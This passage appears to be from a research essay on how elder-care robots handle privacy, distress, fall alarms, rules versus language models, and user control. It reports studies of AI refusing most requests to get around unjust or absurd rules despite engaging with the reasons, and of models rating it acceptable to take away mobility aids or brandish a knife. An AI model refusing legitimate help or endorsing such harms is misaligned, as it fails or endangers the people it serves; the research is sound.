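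The robot also has to find out what someone is wearing. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes Dori, a robot designed to protect a person's dignity by working from the positions of her joints instead of the camera image. Joint positions can show that she is lying down, but not whether she has any clothes on. A robot that follows the curtain rule therefore has to look at her more closely to protect her privacy, unless it asks her or keeps track of the clothes it has helped her put on.

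### Whose scores

Assadi and Inverardi let the user choose the scores and the threshold, which suits a norm that varies so much between people and cultures. However, adding scores is a poor way to express some norms. Suppose a woman does not want strangers to see her without her headscarf. With the scores above, she counts as dressed in a T-shirt and trousers, whatever score she gives the scarf. She could give 0.3 each to tops, bottoms and the scarf, so that she needs all three. But few people would think of this, and the pseudocode would discard two of the three equal scores. It would be much simpler to add a condition that she must be wearing the scarf.

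If she shares a room with a man who is happy to be seen in pyjama bottoms, his threshold might be 0.5. The robot could open the curtains only when each of them is dressed by their own standard. This protects her privacy, but how much daylight he gets then depends on her standard.

When a user can't choose, someone else has to, and the choice depends on who that person is. Kim and colleagues consulted 25 medical staff and 22 care workers about the robot Dori, but no older adults. They asked whether the robot should stop filming at once when its user tells it to. Medical staff mostly thought it should (an average of 5.28, with higher scores meaning stronger agreement), while care workers agreed less (3.82). The researchers based the robot's ethical settings on the care workers' judgements because the robot would take over part of their job.

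### Distress and pain

To judge whether a person is "highly distressed", Assadi and Inverardi use age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Software sorts each value into one of three levels, or partly into two of them. A rule then assigns low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress to each combination of levels. Assadi and Inverardi count 243 combinations, but four inputs with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81.

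Each rule has a distress value and a weight, which equals the weakest match among its four conditions. The distress score is the weighted average of these values. Suppose a medium-distress rule with value 0.5 has weight 0.6, and a high-distress rule with value 0.8 has weight 0.4. The score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62. This is above the paper's cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains, even though the medium-distress rule fits the readings better.

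A more serious problem is that these readings measure bodily strain. For a 40-year-old, the paper treats a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium. That is 50% to 85% of the usual estimated maximum for that age, a range often recommended for exercise. A woman sitting in a panic with a pulse of 120 would therefore count as medium, while someone lying calmly in bed with a fever could score high. The paper illustrates the method with a case study but does not test it on people.

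Facial expressions are another source of evidence. Researchers have studied pain more than other emotions in people with dementia, but laboratory results vary widely. The review *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* reports that one system reached 90% accuracy on its test images. Another reached 73% when it only had to distinguish no pain from the strongest pain in volunteers exposed to heat.

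The best-known tool for assessing pain in care homes is PainChek, a phone app. According to *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, staff had used it on 89,230 residents by June 2023. The app scans the face for nine movements, and a carer checks for the other 33 signs, such as sounds and changes in behaviour. PainChek's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot could detect pain from a face alone.

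*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared PainChek with an older scale in 103 US nursing-home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Two raters, each working independently with a different tool, agreed in 93% of cases of no pain but only 69% of cases of mild pain. Two of the five researchers worked for PainChek, and agreement between two scales does not show that either is right. *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia* (Resnick, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) found signs of pain in 13% of 156 residents based on what they said, and in 27% based on observation.

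Dementia may also change how people's faces show emotion. The review *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly* describes studies in which people with dementia showed more pain and fewer positive emotions in their faces than others did. Software trained on the faces of healthy younger people could easily mistake a contented resident for an unhappy one.

### Assent and confusion

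Robots usually detect assent by listening for a word or waiting for someone to press a button. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that starts a 60-second safety check if its user is lying down or has closed eyes. The robot goes into emergency mode unless the user says "okay" or presses a button. Someone who naps without her hearing aids could therefore miss the check and wake up to an emergency response. A confused woman with a broken hip might say "okay" out of habit and end the check even though she needs help.

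Refusals are just as ambiguous. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* notes that badly managed pain can lead people with dementia to reject care. If a resident pushes away a robot that is helping her into her cardigan, she may not want the cardigan, or her shoulder may hurt. A carer might try the other arm before concluding that she doesn't want it.

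Confusion is probably the hardest condition to detect. A robot can count repeated questions or notice someone walking about at three in the morning, but neither these signs nor a low score on a memory test shows whether the person can make the decision at hand.

### Why many alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a woman falls on one day in 100. Her detector catches 95% of falls and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other days. Over 10,000 days, the results would be:

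| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days with a fall | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 days without a fall | 198 | 9,702 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are real, or about 32%. Detecting every fall would raise that share only to 34%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 83%.

Most people fall less often than this. *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls a year for nursing-home residents, or one every 215 days. At that rate, fewer than one in five alarms from the same detector would signal a real fall.

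The number of false alarms also depends on what the rate is a percentage of. The example uses 2% of days, but many detectors make a new judgement every few seconds. A detector that made a judgement every minute and was wrong 2% of the time would raise 29 false alarms a day. *TaFall* (2026), which describes a thermal detector, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.00126% over 27 days in two care facilities. At that rate, a system that made a judgement every minute would raise one false alarm in 55 days, but one that made a judgement every second would raise about one a day.

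### When to act

An alarm that is probably false may still justify a call. Let *p* be the probability that someone needs help, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the robot calls, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because the call is wasted only if nothing is wrong. If it does not call, the expected cost is *pM*. Calling is better when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

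If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should call whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. If they are equally bad, it should call only when *p* is above 50%. In the example, where 32% of alarms are real, the robot should call if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

The same formula applies to the curtains. If exposing an undressed woman is nine times as bad as refusing to open them for a dressed one, the robot should keep them closed whenever the chance that she is undressed exceeds 10%. Her clothing score is separate from this probability and measures how dressed she is. A score of 0.5 for trousers means that they make her half dressed, not that there is a 50% chance she is wearing them.

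No sensor can supply *F* and *M*. A miss could leave someone on the floor for hours. Junca and Junca cite a study of people over 90 in which about 80% of those who fell were unable to get up by themselves at least once, and three in ten lay there for an hour or more. A false alarm might bring a neighbour to the door or lead paramedics to break it down. To compare these harms, somebody has to decide how much undisturbed sleep or privacy is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk.

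People disagree about how to weigh unnecessary alarms against missed events. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) covers a study in which 30% of patients and relatives regarded alarms that sound when someone gets up as a form of restraint, compared with 21% of staff. People who feel restrained would presumably consider each alarm more harmful. A manufacturer that ships a detector with a fixed threshold has already chosen one weighting for all of them, usually without stating it.

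A fall detector's alarm threshold implies how much worse a missed fall is than a false alarm, and that ratio can be extreme. Aderinola and colleagues tested detectors on recordings of real falls. The best one caught 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour at one threshold, and 94% with 3.41 an hour at a lower threshold. If those rates held all day for someone who falls 1.7 times a year, the lower threshold would add about 82,000 false alarms for each extra fall it caught. It would be worth using only if a miss were at least that many times as bad as a false alarm.

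That figure is rough, because people raise fewer false alarms while asleep, but it shows why a threshold should not be copied from a test to a home. Each test recording lasted 20 minutes and contained a fall, so falls were about 15,000 times as common as in a nursing home.

A robot can often avoid guessing whether to call for help by asking "Are you all right?" first. Suppose a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and a question is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. If the answer always settles the matter, asking is the best option whenever *p*, the probability of an emergency, is between 0.5% and 90%. In practice, answers are unreliable and waiting takes time, so the true range is narrower. A question is also more disruptive at 3 a.m. than at noon.

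### Fall detection in real rooms

Researchers often test detectors on staged falls. *A new design of a fall detection system integrating landmark identification* (2026) reports that a camera system detected 19 of 20 falls in a trial at its author's home. Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, found 13 studies of such technology, six of which tested it only on healthy adults.

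Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, studied falls in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Depth cameras on the ceiling monitored seven residents for 22 to 63 days each, and two researchers reviewed the video. They found 74 falls, of which the AI had detected 39 (53%) and staff had recorded 21 (28%). Staff may have missed some falls because residents got up again before anyone came.

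Fewer than half of the AI's alerts were for real falls. The published percentages imply about 47 false alerts, or one every five or six days for each resident, which seems tolerable. But these residents fell about once every three and a half days on average. If the system performed equally well for someone who falls every 215 days, only about one alert in 75 would be real.

After a software update, the AI detected 23 of 34 falls, but the researchers tested the new version on different residents, so the update may not explain the improvement. The recordings date from 2022 and 2023, and only six residents fell. The study is good evidence that staff miss many falls, but weaker evidence of how well current systems work.

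Junca and Junca, who work for a company developing a home monitor, compared fall detectors in an occupied bedroom. Two conventional detectors that had caught 94% and 100% of staged falls in a laboratory raised 14 to 24 false alarms a day in the bedroom.

| Detector in the bedroom | Staged falls caught, of 9 in view | False alarms in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule based on downward movement | 7 | 23.9 a day |
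| Classifier trained on laboratory falls | 6 | 14.2 a day |
| Gemini, with the original instructions | 4 | None in 76 hours |
| Gemini, with one sentence removed | 9 | None in a sample of 73 clips |

The sentence told Gemini that a person who goes out of view, for example behind furniture, has not fallen. The designers added it because the camera stood behind a bed and the system was reporting falls it had not seen. But the sentence also made Gemini dismiss falls at the edge of the picture. Without it, Gemini caught all nine falls, but twice classed someone deliberately lying down on the floor as a fall. The sentence therefore worked like a threshold, reducing false alarms but increasing missed falls, though its wording doesn't show how many falls would be missed. None of the falls in the test were real, and 76 hours is too short to rule out one false alarm a day.

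### How staff respond

An alarm helps only if somebody responds to it. After too many alarms that need no action, staff tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Stephen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of movement alarms, 11 of them in aged care. Staff were less committed to responding when their workplace overused alarms. In aged care, some staff turned alarms off, left dead batteries in place or said their pagers were broken. In a trial on 18 hospital wards, heavy use of alarms did not lead to significantly fewer falls than reduced use or no use.

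Most of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys, but *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff at three Swedish hospitals confirmed 396,011 alarms. The median was 11 seconds for urgent alarms and 132 seconds for minor ones. Responses to urgent alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while responses to minor alarms slowed by one second for about every five. Ranking alarms by urgency may therefore help staff keep responding quickly to the most important ones. Responding quickly is harder in a care home at night, because one carer may be on another floor helping someone to the toilet.

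Alarm fatigue also complicates the formula for when to act, which treats each alarm separately. If a false alarm makes staff slower to answer the next one, the harm it causes includes part of the harm from a later fall. Suppose a sensitive detector catches 95% of falls but rings so often that staff answer only 60% of its alarms in time. Staff then reach 57% of the people who fall. If a less sensitive detector catches 80% of falls and staff answer 90% of its alarms in time, they reach 72%.

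## Language models as interpreters of norms

Junca and Junca used Gemini to detect falls and increased the number it caught by deleting one sentence from its instructions. Instead of writing a rule for each case, a designer can also give this kind of model general guidance, such as "respect her wishes and keep her safe", and let it work out what the robot should do in each situation. The model may be a large language model, which learns to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images. Its training data covers subjects as varied as hearing aids, tea trays and mourning customs, so it may respond sensibly to situations the designer did not anticipate.

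### From a spoken request to an action

Suppose a woman has sat down in her armchair after lunch, with her walking frame in front of her and half a sandwich on a tray beside her. She waves a hand and says to the robot, "Take that away, would you?"

Google's newest robot models, released in July 2026, show how a robot might handle this. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that receives live video and sound, plans the steps and calls on other software to carry them out, such as a vision-language-action model that converts an instruction and camera images into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) adds that the reasoning model talks with people and tracks progress until the task is finished.

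| Step | What the system has to settle | A failure that nobody may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Which words she spoke | It misses a quiet "not yet" at the end |
| Seeing | What "that" refers to | It picks the frame, though she was waving at the tray |
| Applying the guidance | Whether anything outweighs her request | It overlooks that she needs the frame to reach the toilet |
| Planning | Where "away" is | It chooses the hall cupboard because that is tidy |
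| Moving | How to get past her feet | Few, since a collision is obvious |
| Checking | Whether the job is done | It reports success because the frame is in the cupboard |

Interpretation happens at every step except perhaps the movement itself. A robot with written rules could make the same mistake if nobody had thought of walking frames, but an inspector could read the rules and find the gap. Here the inspector has no such rules to read and, because the model can take in sound directly, may not have a transcript of what it heard either.

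The final check gives less protection than it seems to. Hansen and Xu report that the model is 91.3% accurate at finding when a key event happens, but correctly identifies which of five stages a task has reached only 57.4% of the time. Even perfect accuracy would only confirm that the robot had carried out its plan, so the check would miss the error in this case, which is in the plan itself.

*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model, tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare. Clearing a lunch tray probably isn't healthcare, but moving a frail woman's walking frame is harder to classify, and the developer of a home robot would have to decide whether it counts.

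### The mobility-aid study

Carers routinely move walking frames and wheelchairs, which can help or harm the user depending on who asked for it and whether she can still get about afterwards. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave language models written descriptions of tasks and asked whether it would be acceptable for a robot to do them. The models overwhelmingly rated it acceptable to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user, an act that people who depend on these aids have compared to breaking their leg. Several also rated it acceptable to brandish a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

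The test used written prompts, and no robot acted on the models' answers. The paper first appeared in 2024, and the models it tested are now several generations old. No retest of the same prompts on current models appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the fault persists.

Newer tests require a more specific response than yes or no. *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026) shows a model an image or a sequence of observations and asks it to choose a type of response, such as asking a clarifying question, acting within stated limits or refusing. In the sequences, the model can also recover from a failure or hand over to a person. For the woman in the armchair, the best response is probably to ask "The tray or the frame?" or to move the frame but leave it within reach, neither of which would be an option in a test limited to obeying or refusing.

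### Knowing a norm and acting on it

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) was the first large test of how vision-language models handle everyday physical norms. It consists of 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the camera wearer should do next in 1,077 short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers traced over 70% of errors to mistakes in reasoning about norms and fewer than a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

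Later work has cast doubt on what such scores measure. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's official answers, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. *EgoGapBench* (2026) reused 543 of the questions and added an option describing something that was happening in the video. Models often chose this option, which made them less accurate. Adding an unrelated action did not have this effect. A care robot with this weakness might copy actions that are acceptable for a visitor but not for a robot, such as a granddaughter opening a bedside drawer.

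Li and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with an open one. A model must propose actions, list the visible facts and give reasons connecting the two. Each part receives a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score for a clip is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a sensible action without good reasons gets a low score. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score of the 12 models, at 0.385.

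The 38.5% score is not a grade for competence. When three people each proposed a single action for 30 of the clips, their match with the reference answers averaged 0.257, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.370 on a similar measure over the full set. The comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that a low score often means a reasonable answer was missing from the reference list. Even trained annotators agreed less on the final choice of action (0.61) than on the facts (0.82).

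The most useful evidence for care comes from a test of models' behaviour rather than their opinions. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 550 simulated scenes in which a robot could reach an ordinary goal properly or improperly, for example by going round a private room or walking through it. The instructions did not mention the norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They avoided private rooms 0.7% of the time.

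When the researchers stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8% overall and to 71.3% for private rooms. They then gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help to find out what it lacked.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder, such as "traffic rules" | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
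| A hint from a small model trained to spot relevant norms | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts, with no rule | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the facts helped almost as much as stating the rule, while retrieving general norms barely helped. The model apparently encoded the norm that people knock before entering a bedroom, but did not identify the room as somebody's bedroom. Giving a robot a description of the situation, such as "the door is shut and she is asleep", may therefore help more than loading a care home's policy manual into it. However, the people who wrote the tested descriptions knew which facts mattered, and picking out those facts is a large part of interpreting a norm.

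The scenes were short and synthetic, and another model scored some of the answers. The test also measured what models do without being told the rule, whereas a careful designer would state it. The result with the rule stated is more worrying, because Gemini still broke it in three trials out of ten.

Some norms are local, such as which dining chair belongs to which resident. *NormGym* (2026), another test from November, contains 50 hidden and mostly arbitrary norms, including who may sit where and who may move on which turn. An agent has to work them out from how others react. A care robot would face the same task in a dining room with an unwritten seating plan.

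### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model receives along with its task. In 2009, roboticists explained why nobody could build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model removes this obstacle because it can take instructions in English.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write constitutions from examples. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change to an ordinary photograph of a home or office, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edited the photograph to show it. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules forbidding the bad ones. The researchers also drew on hospital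 injury reports. One example based on these reports describes a 68-year-old woman who cannot reach her top shelf and is about to stand on the edge of a chair.

A model was then prompted to find situations in which the rules gave the wrong answer and to amend them. This resembles the SLEEC group's search for exceptions to the curtain rule, except that a model imagines the difficult cases. Amending the rules raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%. These figures come from ASIMOV, the researchers' own benchmark, and from models that are now old.

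At 84.3% agreement, the model differs from most people on about one judgement in six. Some of these differences are presumably matters of taste, but others could lead to someone being injured. Amending the rules also tended to make them more general, which brings back some of the open texture that detail had removed. However, the researchers found that long, prescriptive constitutions held up better when somebody had tampered with the underlying model. They do not recommend one constitution for everyone, because laws and customs differ.

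The benchmark has had two successors. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests common-sense knowledge of physical safety, such as not handing hot coffee to a child. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced with the July 2026 models, tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that their new model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close. A rule to stop near people is easier to define than most care norms, but a robot that helps someone dress has to come close to them.

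### Reading rules as people read them

Lawyers have tested whether models apply words as people do, some of them using Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from the park. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, summarise a 2024 experiment in which GPT and people agreed reasonably well on which objects count as vehicles. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes similar tests in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. For example, if a household bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a guest who walks in with filthy bare feet follows the wording but defeats the purpose. Earlier studies found that models and people responded to such cases in very similar ways, though the same examples may have appeared in the models' training data.

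Average agreement is of little use if a model's answer changes with the phrasing of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance questions, such as whether a satnav is a car "accessory", and worded each question nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and question produced the same answer every time. When "do you agree that John is covered?" became "do you agree that John is not covered?", the rate at which one large model found him covered shifted by 44 percentage points.

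The test was severe, since one of the nine wordings, "do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?", would confuse many people. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 cases. At best, its answers predicted the majority human view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are more consistent. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review, reports that the leading models depend less on phrasing than small ones but still give some implausible answers. In a care robot, a model may give inconsistent answers if the designer asks it "May I wake her?" in one part of the software and "Should I let her sleep?" in another. Testing either question alone would not reveal the inconsistency.

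Language models can also apply legal rules more strictly than judges do. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the conviction. Sympathy influenced the judges, although it was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done, and most other models behaved similarly. This may be a virtue in court, but in elderly care a resident's distress is often the best reason to depart from the care plan.

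*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) found a related rigidity. The study asked 18 model versions for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that should give way for some other reason. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but this often made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a care home bans visitors after eight, and a dying resident asks a robot to help her brother get in at nine. The robot's language model might well agree that the rule was never meant for her and still decline to help. Calling the night carer would be better than either refusing or opening the door.

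People also interpret rules differently, and agreement among models can hide this. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 Thai law answers. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none, including the stronger ones, reproduced the minority reading. A designer who asked several models about "do not disturb" and found that they agreed might wrongly conclude that the phrase was clear.

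*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this a general objection. When the US judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "physically restrained" means, critics mostly disputed whether the model could find the right answer. The paper questions whether there is a single right answer. Relatives, nurses and residents might disagree about whether a robot standing in a doorway restrains someone, and a model's quick, fluent reply can end a discussion they needed to have.

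The bias towards common opinion can be useful. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared eight models with lay people and lawyers on questions about contracts, and found that most of the models' answers were closer to those of the lay people. An assistive system that follows ordinary expectations is probably easier to live with than one that follows legal reasoning. But it may also apply majority norms to an older person who has unusual habits or comes from a minority culture.

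### Models that draft, people who approve

Designers can also have a model draft rules, ask people who know the residents to correct and approve them, and use a checker to search the result for conflicts. Parts of this process already exist. Sermanet and colleagues generate rules automatically, and Calinescu and colleagues mention a tool that uses a language model to help people debug and resolve faults that a formal checker has found.

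For the walking frame, a model might draft the rule "when asked to remove a walking aid, leave it within the user's reach, unless a carer confirms that it should be taken away." A checker could find that this conflicts with a rule to keep the path to the door clear, because the only space within reach is in front of the chair. The model could then suggest moving the frame to the side of the chair, and a carer would know whether the woman can reach it there with her bad shoulder.

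The weak point is the translation from English into logic. If the model nests two exceptions that the carer meant as alternatives, the checker may still find the result consistent. Carers should therefore approve examples of what the robot would do, including awkward cases, as well as the text of each rule. They also need few enough rules to read, and one constitution in Sermanet and colleagues' paper has 384.

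Another hybrid lets the model choose actions while fixed software blocks the few that must never happen. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next may cover. Combining layers can make failures much rarer. If a model tries to put a walking frame out of reach once in 200 requests and the software blocks 95% of those attempts, the frame ends up out of reach once in 4,000 requests.

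That calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. If a cardigan hangs over the walking frame and the camera software labels it a clothes rack, the model will put it away and the blocking software, which relies on the same label, will not intervene. A tag fixed to the frame would let the blocking software identify it without the camera. This may be more useful than a more capable model, at least for the few objects a resident cannot do without.

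Conversation is harder to constrain. Boi, Massa and colleagues, in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Robotics* (Curry, Piatkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), describe a companion for older adults that runs on the humanoid robots NAO and Pepper. Designers plan the scenarios, such as medication reminders, riddles and stretching, and a language model generates much of the dialogue. Many earlier health-care agents followed fixed dialogue plans, which made them predictable but stiff. The chapter lists problems with language models, including interruptions, repetition, invented facts and outdated information, any of which could worry or confuse an older listener.

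The team's technical validation found the system efficient and feasible, but this does not show whether it responds well when a widow asks where her husband is. A filter can block a wrong dose, but a list of banned words cannot determine whether the system should tell her again that he has died, change the subject or ask what he was like.

### Weighing models against rules

The best argument for models is that life in a home keeps producing cases that no written rule covers. The curtain rule, for example, overlooks a second resident undressing across the room, whom a model looking at the scene might notice. Defenders of rules can answer that the model might also miss the resident, and NormAct supports them, since the models usually missed the norm when given no hint. A written rule covers fewer cases but applies whenever its conditions hold.

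Language models also make it easier to fit care to one person. A model's instructions can include the sentence "She does not want strangers to see her without her headscarf", a preference that the clothing scores of Assadi and Inverardi could barely express. However, the model may not follow the instruction, and it is likely to default to majority customs where nobody has supplied one. Fitting care to the woman therefore seems to depend less on the model's general knowledge of cultures than on somebody asking her what she wants and writing it down.

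The main advantages of rules are predictability and proof. A checker can show that no permitted sequence of events leads to a late emergency call, and nobody can yet offer a comparable guarantee for what a large model will do in an unfamiliar room. Supporters of models can point out that such proofs assume correct sensor readings, and that a predictable rule can still be consistently wrong, as ALMI's original fall rule was for an unconscious person. But once someone had found that fault, one edit fixed it permanently, whereas rewording a model's instructions may fix one case and disturb another, as deleting a sentence did in Junca and Junca.

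Language models are harder to audit than rules in some ways, but they can also help people examine decisions. A log of rules shows which exception applied, while a model's explanation may sound plausible but have little to do with its choice. People can at least read and change a constitution, as Sermanet and colleagues argue, although reading it does not reveal how the model will apply it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that models could also be more objective than judges with political aims in explaining what connects past legal decisions. A care home might similarly use a model to find a pattern in when its nurses have chosen to wake residents, so that the nurses could dispute the pattern before a robot acted on it.

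A language model's judgement also does not resolve the legal difficulty over who held a belief about the resident. The model assesses her when it acts, but it is not a person, so if it stops her at the door, the home still needs a carer who can explain why.

The same robot can rely on a language model's best guess for some tasks and need a fixed rule for others. A best guess is good enough for requests about the woman's tray, because a mistake loses her half a sandwich and she can complain. For requests about her walking frame, the robot needs a fixed rule and has to ask her before moving it, because after a mistake she may try to walk to the toilet without it.

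## Who decides: confirmation, refusal and override

A robot that asks before moving a walking frame gives its user control only if she can hear the question and answer in time. Undo buttons and off switches depend on similar conditions, and a frail user is less likely to meet all of them.

### Four forms of control

Suppose a robot finds its user's bedroom window open on a cold night. The robot could ask her whether to close it, or close it, then tell her and offer to reopen it. It could also close the window without involving her, or leave the decision to a night carer.

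*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) suggests choosing how far to automate a task by how routine it is and how serious a mistake would be. A medication system could send reminders by itself, record each dose but let the user undo the entry, and ask before doing anything rare and serious, such as changing a prescription. This is a sensible starting point, but the user must also be able to work the controls.

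| Form of control | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm first | She hears the question, understands it and answers | She has taken out her hearing aids, and the robot treats silence as a yes |
| Act with undo | She notices what happened, recognises a mistake and reverses it in time | The button disappears while she looks for her glasses |
| Act alone | She agreed to the setting earlier and can change it | Her son chose the setting and she does not know it exists |
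| Hand over to a person | Somebody answers who knows her and has authority to decide | The carer dismisses the alert without coming |

The user has to notice that she has a decision to make, understand what each answer would do, and have the time and physical ability to respond. She must also be able to refuse without a penalty. A robot that repeats its question every ten minutes will wear her down, and she may stop refusing if each refusal brings a visit from the manager.

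How the robot responds to silence matters as much as how it words the question. If she does not answer, a robot that leaves the window open is waiting for her decision, while one that closes it after 30 seconds is acting alone. Acting alone may be right in an emergency, as in ALMI's rule for an unresponsive person on the floor, but nobody should count her silence as agreement.

An undo command cannot reverse everything a robot does. The robot can reopen a window, but it cannot take back a phone call that has already frightened the user's daughter.

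### An experiment with medicines

Researchers You and Zhou compared the first three forms of control using a prototype that recognises a medicine container and records a dose. They recruited 53 adults by email and through community groups. Participants handled placebos or empty containers in three situations: taking a medicine on time, responding late to a reminder, and picking up the wrong container.

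In the confirmation and undo versions, the user started the recognition. The confirmation version recorded the result only after the user approved it, while the undo version recorded it at once and let the user reverse it. The fully automatic version did everything itself and had no routine undo, although it still warned about a wrong medicine.

Of the 53 recruits, 32 completed all three versions, and 27 of those answered every question needed for the autonomy and trust scores. The table shows average scores out of 5.

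| | Confirm first | Record, with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first (32 people) | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Autonomy and control (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust and reliance (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Safety and reassurance (32 people) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Dignity and respect (32 people) | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.34 |
| Interruption, where higher is worse (32 people) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

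Participants clearly liked full automation least, even though it interrupted them least. The evidence that they preferred undo to confirmation is much weaker, because the difference in rankings was not statistically significant. Both versions scored significantly higher than full automation on autonomy, but only undo did on trust.

The autonomy score is partly circular because two of its four questions were about whether users could confirm decisions beforehand and reverse them afterwards, which the fully automatic version did not allow. But participants also felt less in control of that version (3.26, compared with 4.00 for the confirmation version and 4.07 for the undo version), so circularity does not explain the whole difference.

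On confirming decisions, participants oddly gave 4.21 to the undo version, which never asked them to confirm anything, and only 3.96 to the version that did. They gave the fully automatic version 3.15, slightly above the neutral midpoint. Perhaps they counted starting the recognition as a kind of confirmation, or gave higher marks to whichever version they liked. Some may also not have known which controls they had, even though the session was designed to compare those controls. An older person who read the instructions months ago is unlikely to do better.

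Participants also disagreed about which tasks to automate. Eighteen thought the system could record routine doses fully automatically, and eighteen thought it should ask for confirmation first. More people (25) were willing to automate reminders.

### Why some older people preferred full automation

You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults, whose preferences were quite different from the questionnaire results. Five preferred full automation, three preferred undo and three preferred confirmation. Only three people ranked full automation first in the questionnaire, so at least two of the five interviewees who preferred it either were not among the 32 respondents or gave a different answer there. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

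Interviewees with hand tremor, weak eyesight or poor memory described confirmation as extra work. One found it hard to confirm repeatedly on a small screen, and liked the automatic version because it left less to remember and let the family check the records. Someone with a tremor may press "no" when she means "yes" and then have to work out how to correct the mistake. A system that asks fewer questions may leave her more energy for the decisions she cares about.

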